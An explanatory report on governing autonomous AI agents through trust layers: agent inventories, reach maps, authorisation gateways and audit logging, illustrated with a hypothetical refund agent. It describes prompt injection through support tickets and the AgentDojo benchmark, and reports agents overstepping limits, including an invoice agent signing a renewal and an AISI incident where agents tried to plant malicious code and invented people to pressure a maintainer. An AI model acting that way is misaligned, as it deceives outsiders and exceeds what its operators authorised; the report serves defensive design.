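# Trust layers for autonomous AI agents: mapping and governing API calls and sensitive data in real time

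## What a trust layer is and what it must do

A trust layer is the set of controls between a company's AI agents and the systems, data and people they interact with. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. Each step is a tool call, which is a request to run a named function with particular arguments. A tool call is usually an API call, a request from one program to another. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that gives agents one standard way to reach applications on the same machine or across a network.

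AI agents need controls beyond those companies already apply to their staff and software, because an agent may carry on where a person or an ordinary program would have stopped. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invoice. An employee compares the invoice with the purchase order, notices that something looks odd and asks a manager. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the invoice doesn't fit them. An agent interprets the invoice and related emails, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing. It works at the speed of software but doesn't follow a fixed path.

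### The refund agent

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent with five tools to handle 500 customer tickets a day. The agent makes about 20 tool calls per ticket, or about 10,000 a day.

| Tool | What it does | Who can write what comes back |
|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | Returns the customer's message | Anyone who can open a ticket |
| get_customer | Returns the customer's record | The shop, and the customer for fields such as name and address |
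| issue_refund | Pays out up to 200 euros | The shop's payment system |
| send_email | Sends a message to any address | The shop's mail system |
| fetch_url | Returns a web page | Whoever runs the page |

Outsiders control all of the ticket text and web pages this agent reads, and part of the customer record. The agent can send out money with issue_refund and information with send_email, and the shop can't reliably take back either. Even fetch_url sends data out, since its request goes to a server that somebody else runs.

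Each payment is modest, but an agent that paid the maximum once on every ticket would give away 100,000 euros a day. A person who spent ten seconds checking each call would need almost 28 hours to check one day's calls, so the checking has to be mostly automatic.

### A product name that spread

The commercial use of "trust layer" dates back to at least 12 June 2023, when Salesforce (2023), which makes customer-management software, announced its Einstein GPT Trust Layer. Companies worried then that employees would paste customer data into a language model and that the model's provider would keep it. Salesforce's layer sat between the application and the model to prevent that, and handled the text going into the model and coming out.

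Salesforce's *The Enterprise AI Agent Era*, a later, undated description, still puts the Trust Layer in that position. The layer masks sensitive data before it reaches the model, stops the provider from storing it and flags toxic language. Agents' API calls go through a separate product, a gateway that supports MCP. In Salesforce's terms, the trust layer would hide a customer's name from the refund agent's model, and the gateway would govern the refund.

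Other firms use the term differently. *The AI Trust Layer*, from the data-governance software company Collibra, places the layer between AI systems and the business systems they act on, where it supplies context (what the data mean and where they come from) and exerts control. *Why agentic AI governance needs real-time trust layers*, from the consultancy EY, describes the trust layer as a "playbook" that covers real-time monitoring, routes for passing big decisions to people, and decision rights that depend on how much freedom an agent has. A buyer who asked all three firms for a trust layer would therefore get a prompt filter from the first, a data catalogue with a policy engine from Collibra, and consulting from EY.

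Defining a trust layer by what it must do is more useful than defining it by where its parts sit or who sells them. The layer has five jobs.

A trust layer has five jobs. First, it must map which agents exist and what each can reach. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds, for example, needs to know that the agent exists, who owns it, and that its send_email tool accepts any address. The layer must also record what agents do in enough detail that someone can later reconstruct why a refund went out. It must decide whether to authorise each call before the call takes effect. It must control data flows, because calls that are harmless on their own can do damage together. An agent that calls get_customer and then send_email may be sending a routine reply or leaking a customer's record. Finally, the layer must respond to problems by stopping an agent, withdrawing its access and repairing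 what it did.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) proposes a similar set from a governance perspective. Its five elements are identity, behaviour, data governance, segmentation (where an agent can go) and incident response. It doesn't treat mapping as a separate job, but it does require every agent to have a unique identifier, an owner and a list of capabilities. Collibra's "context" is deliberately left out of the five jobs because providing better data is part of building a good agent. Better data may well make an agent right more often. Collibra cites a KU Leuven test in which accuracy rose from 62% to 92%, but something is still needed to catch the 8% of answers that are wrong.

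### Three older ideas

Most of the theory behind the third job, authorising, is about fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do it. The panel found that designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents. The panel instead assumed a malicious user who could write and run any program on the shared machine.

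A reference monitor allows or blocks a program's attempts to reach data or other programs. It must check every attempt, the programs it checks must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

Each condition is easy to break. If the refund agent's process holds the password to the payment system, the agent can pay refunds without going through the checker. If the agent can edit the file that contains its rules, it can change them. A second AI model that judges the first one's calls may be a useful adviser, but it fails the third condition and so is not a reference monitor, because nobody can yet verify a large language model in the sense Anderson's panel had in mind.

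The panel also argued that security is unlikely to work when added to a finished system. This argument counts against trust layers, which vendors often sell as additions to existing agents. The best reply is that a trust layer controls the agent's access to money and data rather than trying to make the agent itself secure. For this to work, the company has to change the agent's surroundings so that every route to money or data runs through the checker. If the old routes stay open, the checker provides little protection.

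Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) turned this thinking into design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Fail-safe defaults forbid any access that the rules don't explicitly permit. Least privilege limits each program and user to the permissions the job requires, so get_customer would return only the record of the customer who opened the ticket.

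Zero trust applies these principles to company networks. The older approach was to defend the edge of the network and trust whatever was inside it. Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* traces the change from least privilege in 1975, through the analyst John Kindervag, who coined the name in 2010, to SP 800-207, a reference architecture that the US standards agency NIST published in 2020. In that architecture, a request is not trusted just because it comes from inside the network. A decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a separate enforcement point carries out the decision.

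For the refund agent, the enforcement point might be a gateway in front of the payment system. When the agent calls issue_refund for 80 euros, the gateway holds the call and sends the decision point a description of it that gives the agent, ticket, customer and amount. The decision point checks the rules and returns a ruling, and the gateway passes the call on or refuses it. Separating the two points lets a company keep one set of rules for many gateways. It also adds an exchange of messages to every call and a new way to fail, because the decision point may not reply. The gateway needs an instruction for that case, which under the principle of fail-safe defaults would be to refuse the call.

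### Manipulated, overreaching or simply wrong

An agent can do damage for three quite different reasons, and a defence against one may do nothing about the others.

The best-known threat is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text it reads as instructions. According to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), this happens because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and have no formal way to tell them apart. Someone who writes instructions into a support ticket may therefore be able to use the refund agent's tools with the shop's authority.

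An agent can also exceed its task without anyone prompting it to. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is on the approved list, the amount is within the limit, and every component permits the payment. But a renewal is a contract, and the organisation never authorised the agent to sign one.

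The third reason is ordinary error, such as misreading an order number and refunding the wrong person. EY remarks that even 98% accuracy is too low for work such as finance. If each of the refund agent's 20 calls on a ticket is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about two in three tickets get through without a mistake, leaving about 166 a day with at least one. Many of those mistakes would be trivial, such as fetching a page twice, but a filter for malicious text would catch none of them.

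Overreach was the most speculative of the three until recently. The clearest evidence so far is *Incident Report*, an account by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, of its own tests. In July 2026 AISI ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

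AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' misuse filters, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed. They could do more than anyone had meant them to do, without having to break out of anything. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

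The report doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how often to expect this. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, about one in five, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belong to a single line of activity. AISI is also unsure how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage from the technical report quoted by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The runs also tested a hacking agent with an open connection and its filters off, which is very different from a refund agent with five tools.

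The timing does carry over. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff shut everything down within about an hour of being alerted. So AISI could respond quickly and had records good enough to reconstruct events, but nothing was approving or blocking the agents' actions before they took effect. AISI has since said it will build monitoring that can block actions during a run.

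### Zero trust for agents, and its critics

Two months before that incident, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a framework for companies that deploy agents. Its announcement, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), concedes that traditional access controls will not stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. The framework sorts controls into three tiers, with eight phases for putting them in place. The announcement calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but the guide itself uses Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, according to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) and IDSA's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework*. This report uses the guide's names. Pomerium, which sells access-control software, summarises the tiers roughly as follows.

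| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic ID, short-lived credentials | Managed certificates | Identity anchored in hardware |
| Access | Fixed roles, deny by default | Rules that weigh context, such as time and data sensitivity | Fresh authorisation at every action |
| Isolation | Services accept only named callers | A separate sandbox for each agent | Confidential computing |
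| Recording | Logs with request numbers | Unalterable logs, traces across agents | Full provenance |
| Response | Alert thresholds and triage | Automatic containment | Prepared response playbooks |

Most organisations should aim for the Enterprise tier. Oddly, the table includes authorisation at every action, rather than once per session, only in the top tier, which the guide intends for regulated industries and similar cases. Saltzer and Schroeder's older rule is to check every access from the start. That rule looks better for agents, because the refund agent reads the ticket after its session has begun, and the ticket may cause it to misbehave.

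The framework also includes "least agency", which the software-security group OWASP has promoted. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and least agency also limits how much it may decide. The shop would follow it by giving its agent a function that returns one customer's record, instead of letting the agent write its own database queries. The newsletter Resilient Cyber makes a related distinction between hard and soft boundaries. An instruction in the agent's prompt never to refund more than 200 euros is a soft boundary because it works only if the model complies, while the same limit enforced by the payment system is a hard one.

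Critics have mostly asked whether zero trust suits agents. Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, objects that the framework reuses methods designed for slower, simpler and more predictable systems, and expects many of the controls to be out of date by the time a company has installed them. Resilient Cyber is more favorable but raises the same concern. A conventional service makes the calls in its code, but an agent allowed to read customer records and send email could email those records without breaking any access rule.

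This criticism is partly right. Unpredictable behaviour doesn't rule out a reference monitor, which Anderson's panel conceived for hostile users running programs of their own choosing. The problem is the list of permissions the monitor checks. For ordinary software, this list comes close to describing what the program will do, but an agent's list has to cover every task the agent might get, so it permits far too much on any one task. Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* identifies the same gap, that someone still has to decide whether a particular action, with particular data, belongs to the task. Diffuser says Anthropic's paper gets the history of zero trust wrong, but thinks the strategy needed no rewriting and treats least agency as an extension of least privilege. The two views are compatible. The architecture can stay, but its rules need to be much more specific to the task.

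### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is a commonly used test environment for comparing defences against prompt injection. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with working tools and made-up data. There are 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 security cases. In each case, the attacker's text is somewhere the agent will plausibly read it, such as in an email.

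When a run ends, ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated world to check, for example, whether the bill was paid or the money went to the attacker. The designers avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Task completion is the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes, and attack success is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. The paper reports task completion both with and without an attack, so later studies may quote either figure. Neither measure means much alone, since a layer that blocked every call would reduce both to zero. Weak models can also look safe because they fail at tasks. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, as the others often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the injection had worked.

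The first results came from models that are now old. All of them completed less than 66% of the tasks even with no attack. Attacks on the best performers succeeded in under 25% of cases, or 8% with a separate attack detector in place. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it now has over 900 pairs of tasks, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers.

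Even if each attack has only an 8% chance of success, an attacker can open more than one ticket, and nine independent attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. The 8% figure also depends on which attacks the testers thought to try, which is why Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks designed to beat a particular defence. Anderson had the same reservation about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers to test them, because a team's failure left it unknown whether the system was secure.

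AgentDojo also covers only one of the three kinds of harm. Its attack success score measures how often an agent carries out an attacker's goal, so an agent that behaved as AISI's did, without any injected text, would not raise the score.

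## Finding the agents and mapping what they can reach

AgentDojo tests an agent whose tools are already known, but a company often has to find out which tools its agents have, because employees can set up agents without telling anyone. A gateway's rules apply only to calls that pass through it, so the inventory has to come first.

### Where to look for agents

No single source lists every agent, and each of the six usual ones has its own blind spots.

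| Source | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform registries | Agents built on a platform the company manages | Anything built elsewhere |
| OAuth grants | Applications that employees have allowed to act on their accounts, with the permissions given | Agents that use a password, an API key or a session the user has already opened |
| Network traffic | Connections from the company's network to known AI services | Local models, laptops on other networks, services with unfamiliar names |
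| Endpoint scans | Agents installed or running on company machines, and their settings | Agents in the cloud or on personal devices, and short runs between scans |
| Code repositories | Agents in the company's own source code | Bought products, and scripts nobody uploaded |
| Billing records | Paid subscriptions and model usage | Free tools, personal bank cards, local models |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorise an application without giving it a password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), describes OAuth as MCP's main method for authorising agents. Reviewing OAuth grants is therefore an easy place to start.

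The hardest agents to find are those running under somebody's own account. Suppose a support worker at the shop writes a short script that reads tickets through the worker's login, passes them to a language model and drafts replies. The script has no registry entry or OAuth grant, and the ticket system logs its requests as the worker's. If the worker pays for the model privately, it won't appear in the shop's billing records. Network logs may contain a connection to an AI company, but not the name of the program that opened it, and if the model runs on the laptop, there is no outside connection to log.

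An endpoint scan has the best chance of finding this script. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a scanner for Windows laptops and tested what it could detect. They argue that behaviour alone isn't enough, because ordinary software, such as a package installer, also keeps a connection open to a distant server while it runs commands. Their scanner therefore also identifies the remote service, using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 AI service entries, and checks settings and what the machine has run before.

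The developers tested the scanner on 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, running each five times on one workstation. Two simple behavioural rules wrongly flagged every "twin", a copy of an agent that connects to a non-AI service instead of an AI one. The scanner flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs. This was a small test by the scanner's own developers, who don't claim it can rank products.

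The scanner missed very short-lived agents, agents using undeclared relays, and agents inside Windows' built-in Linux environment. It caught an intermittent agent in only about one scan in three. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would all miss such an agent about 4% of the time (two thirds to the power of eight). But an agent that always starts just after the hourly scan could escape all eight, so it makes sense to vary the scan times.

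There seems to be no independent count of how many unregistered agents a typical company has. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. The same vendor estimates, based on customers of its own discovery product, that security teams know of roughly a third of their organisation's AI. Those customers had a reason to look for unknown AI, and the vendor benefits from reporting a large gap. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people, 44% of employees admitted using AI against company policy, but that figure covers chatbots as well as agents.

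Because detection is unreliable, the shop should also start from what it wants to protect. It can list every account and key that can pay a refund or read customer records, then check who or what uses each one. An undiscovered agent on a support worker's laptop can generally do only what the worker can do. If support staff can export the whole customer database, the shop should assume some agent can too.

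### What a register entry contains

The register needs one entry per agent. The refund agent's might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer support, by name |
| Purpose | Answer tickets about orders and pay refunds that the returns policy allows |
| Model | Provider, model, exact version and where it runs |
| Tools | The five tools, with the limit on each: 200 euros for issue_refund, none for send_email or fetch_url |
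| Credentials | Identifiers and permissions of the keys to the ticket, customer, payment and mail systems, but never the keys themselves |
| Data classes | Customers' personal data; text written by outsiders |
| Risk tier | High |
| Expiry date | 90 days after approval, unless the owner renews it |

These fields are a reasonable choice, not a standard. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking which metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether it should be permanent or last for one task. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a longer list that includes the agent's memory, approval steps, logs and emergency stop. It also accepts "unknown" as an entry, which is much better than a guess.

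The purpose should be narrow enough to exclude some actions, as the entry above excludes signing up for a courier's subscription. "Help customers" would permit almost anything. The expiry date ensures that abandoned agents lose their access when nobody renews their entries.

Risk tiers are hard to assign. Dutta and Moharir calculate an agent's risk score from its autonomy, most powerful tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory and weak governance. Among 13 open-source agents, seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools, but only one scored in the "High" band. Dutta and Moharir accept that people need to calibrate the thresholds. A simpler rule may work better at first, placing an agent in the top tier if it can spend money without approval or if outsiders could use it to extract private data.

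A full register can also make a company think it controls more than it does. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), an analyst report on governance products, warns that a product may inventory AI across a whole company yet control only part of it. The shop could add a note to each tool saying which checkpoint enforces its limit, which for send_email would today be "none".

### The agent bill of materials

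Someone can fill in the owner and purpose by hand, but the technical fields change too often for that. An agent bill of materials is a machine-readable list of an agent's parts. It builds on the software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a program so that a company can find every program that uses a faulty package. A software bill of materials for the refund agent would include the library that sends email, but it wouldn't show that the agent is allowed to email any address.

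*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) identifies three additions that agents need: the model and its training data, since a version number can't fully describe how a model behaves; the text loaded at the start of a run, such as system prompts and stored memories; and the connected MCP servers, which can feed the agent new instructions while it works.

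The most developed proposal is part of the Agent Control Standard (ACS), an open specification that now belongs to OWASP's generative AI project, according to OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. Version 0.1.0 divides an agent into seven types of component: models, MCP servers, other agents it communicates with, tools, knowledge sources, memory stores and the agent's own declared capabilities. Each type has required fields. For example, a tool's entry includes a general capability such as "network.egress", which means the tool can send data out over the network. Both send_email and fetch_url would have that label.

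When a session starts, before any content arrives, the agent's side sends the full list of the agent's components to a "Guardian", a separate checker that can allow, refuse or modify the agent's actions. The Guardian can refuse the session if the list includes a banned component. If a component changes later, the agent's side sends an update, and both the list and the update go into the audit record. But updates are part of an optional extension. Without it, an agent could add a tool halfway through a session and the Guardian would still have only the old list.

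The standard is young, and its text describes the conversions to established formats (CycloneDX, SPDX and SWID) as working drafts. A roadmap in a copy of the Agent Control Standard repository leaves the conversion software to a later version. The component fields also omit the owner, the credentials and the class of data in each store, so the list supplements the register rather than replacing it. Because the list comes from the agent's side, a faulty or compromised platform could leave something out, so endpoint and code scans are a useful cross-check.

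A more basic weakness of scanning tools is that many list parts without recording how they connect. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared several tools on a sample of 100 agent projects. Trusera's tool produced 3,615 entries and no links between them, while Cisco's produced 141 entries and 22 links. The paper's own tool, also called AgentFlow, produced 2,295 entries and 1,008 links. Without links, a reviewer can tell that a project contains an email tool and a customer database, but not whether the same agent uses both.

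### Finding and classifying the data

The map also has to cover data. The organization first has to list its data stores, including less obvious ones such as shared folders, mailboxes, backups and the agent's own logs. It then classifies each store, for example as public, internal, personal or secret.

Software does most of the work of identifying sensitive data. It looks for patterns, compares values with known records, reads column names or applies a trained model to the text. All of these methods produce errors. Payment card numbers include a check digit, which lets a scanner reject most random strings of digits, but about one in ten passes by chance. A scanner that relied on this test alone could therefore mistake around 5,000 entries in a table of 50,000 order numbers of the same length for card numbers. Scanners also often miss sensitive data in free text. A customer who writes "the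 brace hurts since my operation" has disclosed health information without using any pattern a scanner would look for.

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when sensitive files are rare. Suppose the shop scans 100,000 files, 2,000 of which contain personal data, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of the files with personal data and 95% of those without. It flags 1,900 of the 2,000 sensitive files, but it also flags 4,900 harmless ones, so 72% of its alarms are false. With a higher threshold, the classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more sensitive files.

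A false alarm makes the agent less useful, while a miss leaves a store of private data off the map. When a store holds free text written by outsiders, it is safer to classify the whole store by its source. The shop would treat every ticket as personal data, even if the scanner doesn't flag it.

Combined data may also belong in a more sensitive class than any of its parts. A delivery date and a street name may each be harmless, but together they can reveal when a house is empty. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how a company should decide the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, especially after the agent gains new tools. Classifying stores in advance can't fully answer that, which is one reason to label data at run time as well.

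### Drawing the reach map

The reach map is a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The points are agents, credentials, tools, data stores and recipients. The shop can build the map in two passes.

The first pass maps what each agent is authorized to reach by linking each agent to the tools it may call, each tool to the credential it uses, and each credential to the data stores and services it opens. For example, the refund agent's issue_refund tool uses the payment key, which opens the payment system. Its fetch_url tool reaches the open web without a credential, so an inventory built only from credentials would miss it.

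The second pass maps the flow of information. It draws an arrow to the agent from every store the agent can read, and an arrow from the agent to every recipient it can send to. Anything a language model reads may influence anything it writes, so anyone using the map has to assume that data from any of these stores can reach any of these recipients.

An agent is dangerous when three things meet in it: text that outsiders can write, private data, and a channel to the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In the refund agent it produces this path:

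ticket text → read_ticket → agent → get_customer → customer record → agent → send_email → an outsider's address

An agent has U × P × X leak routes, where U is the number of sources outsiders can write to, P is the number of private stores and X is the number of outbound channels. Outsiders can write to three of the refund agent's sources (tickets, web pages, and the customer-record fields that customers fill in). If we count customer records as the only private store, and emails and web requests as the two channels, the agent has 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 leak routes. It also has three payment routes, one from each of the three sources to issue_refund, and these need no private data.

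| Set-up | Outsider-written sources | Outbound channels | Leak routes | Payment routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five tools | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| fetch_url limited to the shop's own pages | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| fetch_url removed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| fetch_url removed; get_customer and send_email limited to the ticket's customer | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing fetch_url cuts the leak routes from six to two because the tool is both a source and a channel. Limiting it to the shop's own pages has the same effect, but only if those pages contain no text written by outsiders. Product reviews, for example, would restore the third source. The limit also has to apply to redirects to other sites.

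Closing the last two leak routes requires limits on two tools. If only send_email is limited, a customer could still try to get another customer's record sent to their own address. With both tools limited, personal data can go only to the person it concerns, provided the shop has checked that whoever opened the ticket is the customer they claim to be. The payment routes remain because the agent has to pay refunds in response to what customers write, so rules on each refund have to limit the damage.

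Splitting the work between two agents doesn't necessarily help. Suppose one agent reads tickets and writes summaries, and another reads the summaries, looks up customers and sends email. The first agent has no private data or outbound channel, but its summaries carry outsiders' text to the second, which has both. The search therefore has to follow arrows through shared files, memory and other agents, as well as checking each agent separately.

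Wang and colleagues ran a related search on real source code using AgentFlow, which looks for paths by which text in a prompt can influence the arguments of a sensitive tool. These paths don't have to involve private data, so the findings resemble the payment routes more than the leak routes. AgentFlow flagged 238 of 5,399 open-source projects, and the most common risk, sending data out, appeared in 129 of those flagged.

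Two of AgentFlow's authors checked 100 of its reports by hand and found that 73 were real risks. Most of the others traced real paths, but to fairly harmless tools such as a restricted calculator. The two also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report and found nine missed risks, so a clean result helps narrow the search but doesn't prove that an agent is safe. AgentFlow covers only Python programs written with five agent frameworks, so bought products and agents built without code need another method.

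The map should also show the credentials and components behind each tool. For example, a get_customer tool might return one record at a time but use a key that can read the whole database. An attacker who took over the tool could then read the whole database too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, describes a similar case with a support-ticket agent. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component that has broad access, uses permissions the system checked only at start-up, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A map that left out the scheduling component would not show this route.

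### When the map goes out of date

The map can become wrong even if nobody changes the agent's code. The operator of an MCP server may add a tool, or rewrite the description the model uses to choose between tools. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that misleading descriptions can distort that choice, and that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A company can keep a digital fingerprint of each description it approves and block the tool when the fingerprint changes. It should also treat an outside supplier of descriptions as someone who can write text the agent reads.

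Agents that create other agents are a harder problem. Canale and Soulis model the number of unapproved scripts, automations and agents in a company, X, from one month to the next:

X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) × X(this month) + ρA

Here δ is the share that the company retires or people abandon each month, φ is the share that can itself create more, and σ is how many each of those creates per month. The A employees who use unapproved agents add ρ each, which gives the last term, ρA. If σφ is larger than δ, the total grows exponentially even if no new employee takes up an agent. In the paper's example σφ is 0.1, so retiring 5% a month leads to unlimited growth, while retiring 15% lets the total settle at ten items per employee. Nobody has measured σ, and the model leaves out practical limits such as computing budgets. It still shows that a one-off clean-up isn't enough, because whether the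 total keeps growing depends on the rate of removal. A simple precaution is to refuse credentials to any new agent until it has its own register entry, with the same owner as the agent that created it.

Comparing each version of the register with the last one catches changes that somebody has declared. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to their agents' entries, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified the type of change every time. But they made the changes in the very files that the software compares, so the test doesn't show whether it would notice a change that nobody recorded. The shop needs scheduled scans as well as these triggers:

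| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new tool, MCP server or tool description | Block it, redraw the agent's arrows and approve it again |
| A new model or model version | Update the entry and repeat the agent's tests |
| Wider permissions on a credential | Recalculate every path that uses the credential |
| A new kind of data in a store | Reclassify the store, then recalculate |
| An agent creates another agent | Register the new one before it gets any access |
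| The owner leaves or the entry expires | Suspend the agent until someone takes responsibility |

AgentFlow took a median of about 14 seconds to analyse a whole project, so the shop can redraw the map after every change and again each night.

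## Recording every interaction as it happens

A company needs to know what an agent did, as well as what the reach map says it could do. Suppose a customer complains that the refund for her order went to somebody else. The shop has to work out which agent paid it, using which data, on whose authority and why. It can do that only if its systems recorded the facts it needs when the refund was made.

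*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures two ways a record can fall short. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields kept for each recorded action. A log that includes a database call but omits the query and the result has full coverage but poor fidelity. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds. It therefore makes sense to write the rules first and derive the fields from them.

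### What one record holds

Here is a record of the refund agent paying 80 euros on one ticket.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time | Event 7141, 12 October 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | When did it happen? |
| Principal | Head of customer support, under the returns policy | On whose authority? |
| Agent | refund-agent, version 14, with the exact model version | Who acted? |
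| Task | Answer ticket 48213 | What was it for? |
| Parent step | The agent's run on ticket 48213 | What was it part of? |
| Tool | issue_refund | What did the agent ask for? |
| Arguments | Order 99120, 80 euros, to the original payment card | With what details? |
| Labels | Order number from the ticket (outsider-written); amount from the customer's record (personal data) | Where did the details come from? |
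| Policy version | Refund rules, version 27 | Which rules applied? |
| Decision | Allowed: under 200 euros, and the order belongs to the ticket's customer | Why did the layer permit it? |
| Result | Paid, payment reference P-55810 | What happened? |

The principal is the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses. For a refund, this is the head of support, who has authority to pay out the shop's money and has passed a limited part of that authority to the agent. The customer is easy to enter by mistake because they asked for the refund, but they have no authority to pay it.

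*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) contains a similar sample entry, which also identifies the agent's plan and the token that gave it permission. An investigator could use those fields to find every call that used a particular permission after the agent changed its plan. The paper also adds a fingerprint of the information behind each policy decision, so that someone can later check whether they are looking at the same information.

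The gateway should write the record in two parts, one before the call and one after. If it crashes during a payment, the log will then have an entry with no result, and somebody will know to check the payment system. If the gateway wrote everything afterwards, the same crash could leave no record of the payment. If it can't write the first part, it should refuse the call.

Refused calls need records too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell an ordinary message from an attempt to get round the rules.

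### Traces, spans and OpenTelemetry

The refund is one of about 20 calls on the ticket, and tracing software links them. A span is the record of one operation, with a name, a start time, an end time and other details. A trace is the set of spans that belong to one piece of work. Each span carries the trace's identifier, its own identifier and that of its parent, the larger operation it belongs to. Software can use these to rebuild a tree:

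```
ticket 48213
└─ refund-agent run
   ├─ read_ticket
   ├─ get_customer
   ├─ model call
   └─ issue_refund
      └─ payment system: pay 80 euros
```

The tree shows which operation contained which, but not what each step relied on. From the tree alone, an investigator would have to guess that the order number came from read_ticket. The labels in the refund record give the source of each argument.

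OpenTelemetry, an open project that publishes common formats for trace data, is developing conventions for generative AI so that one supplier's tools can interpret another's traces. For example, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends naming a model call's span after the operation and the model. Other parts of the conventions cover agents and MCP.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions aren't finished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved them into their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes by version. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a saved search on the old name would miss newer records. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and 1.39 added MCP.

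None of the additions on Greptime's list covers the principal, the policy version or the decision. The shop can use the conventions for the technical fields, note their version in each record and define the rest itself. It also has to switch off sampling for audit records, because many tracing systems keep only a fraction of traces to save storage. That is fine for finding slow code, but at 10% sampling the shop would have no record of nine in ten refunds.

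Calls between agents stay in the same trace only if every program passes on the trace's identifier. On the web, programs usually pass it in a header called traceparent, which also holds the identifier of the caller's span. The receiving program puts the trace's identifier on its own spans and records the caller's span as their parent. An MCP message can carry the same values in its metadata, which helps when a tool runs on the same machine and there are no web headers.

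The link often breaks when work passes through a shared file, an email or another company. For example, if the shop's refund agent asks a courier's agent whether a parcel has come back, and the courier's agent starts a new trace, the shop's trace ends at the question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping the trail coherent. The shop and the courier may not share such a layer, in which case they would need to agree to store each other's reference numbers.

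Anyone who learns a trace identifier can copy it, so it doesn't prove who made a call. The gateway should create the identifier when the ticket arrives and check the caller's credentials separately.

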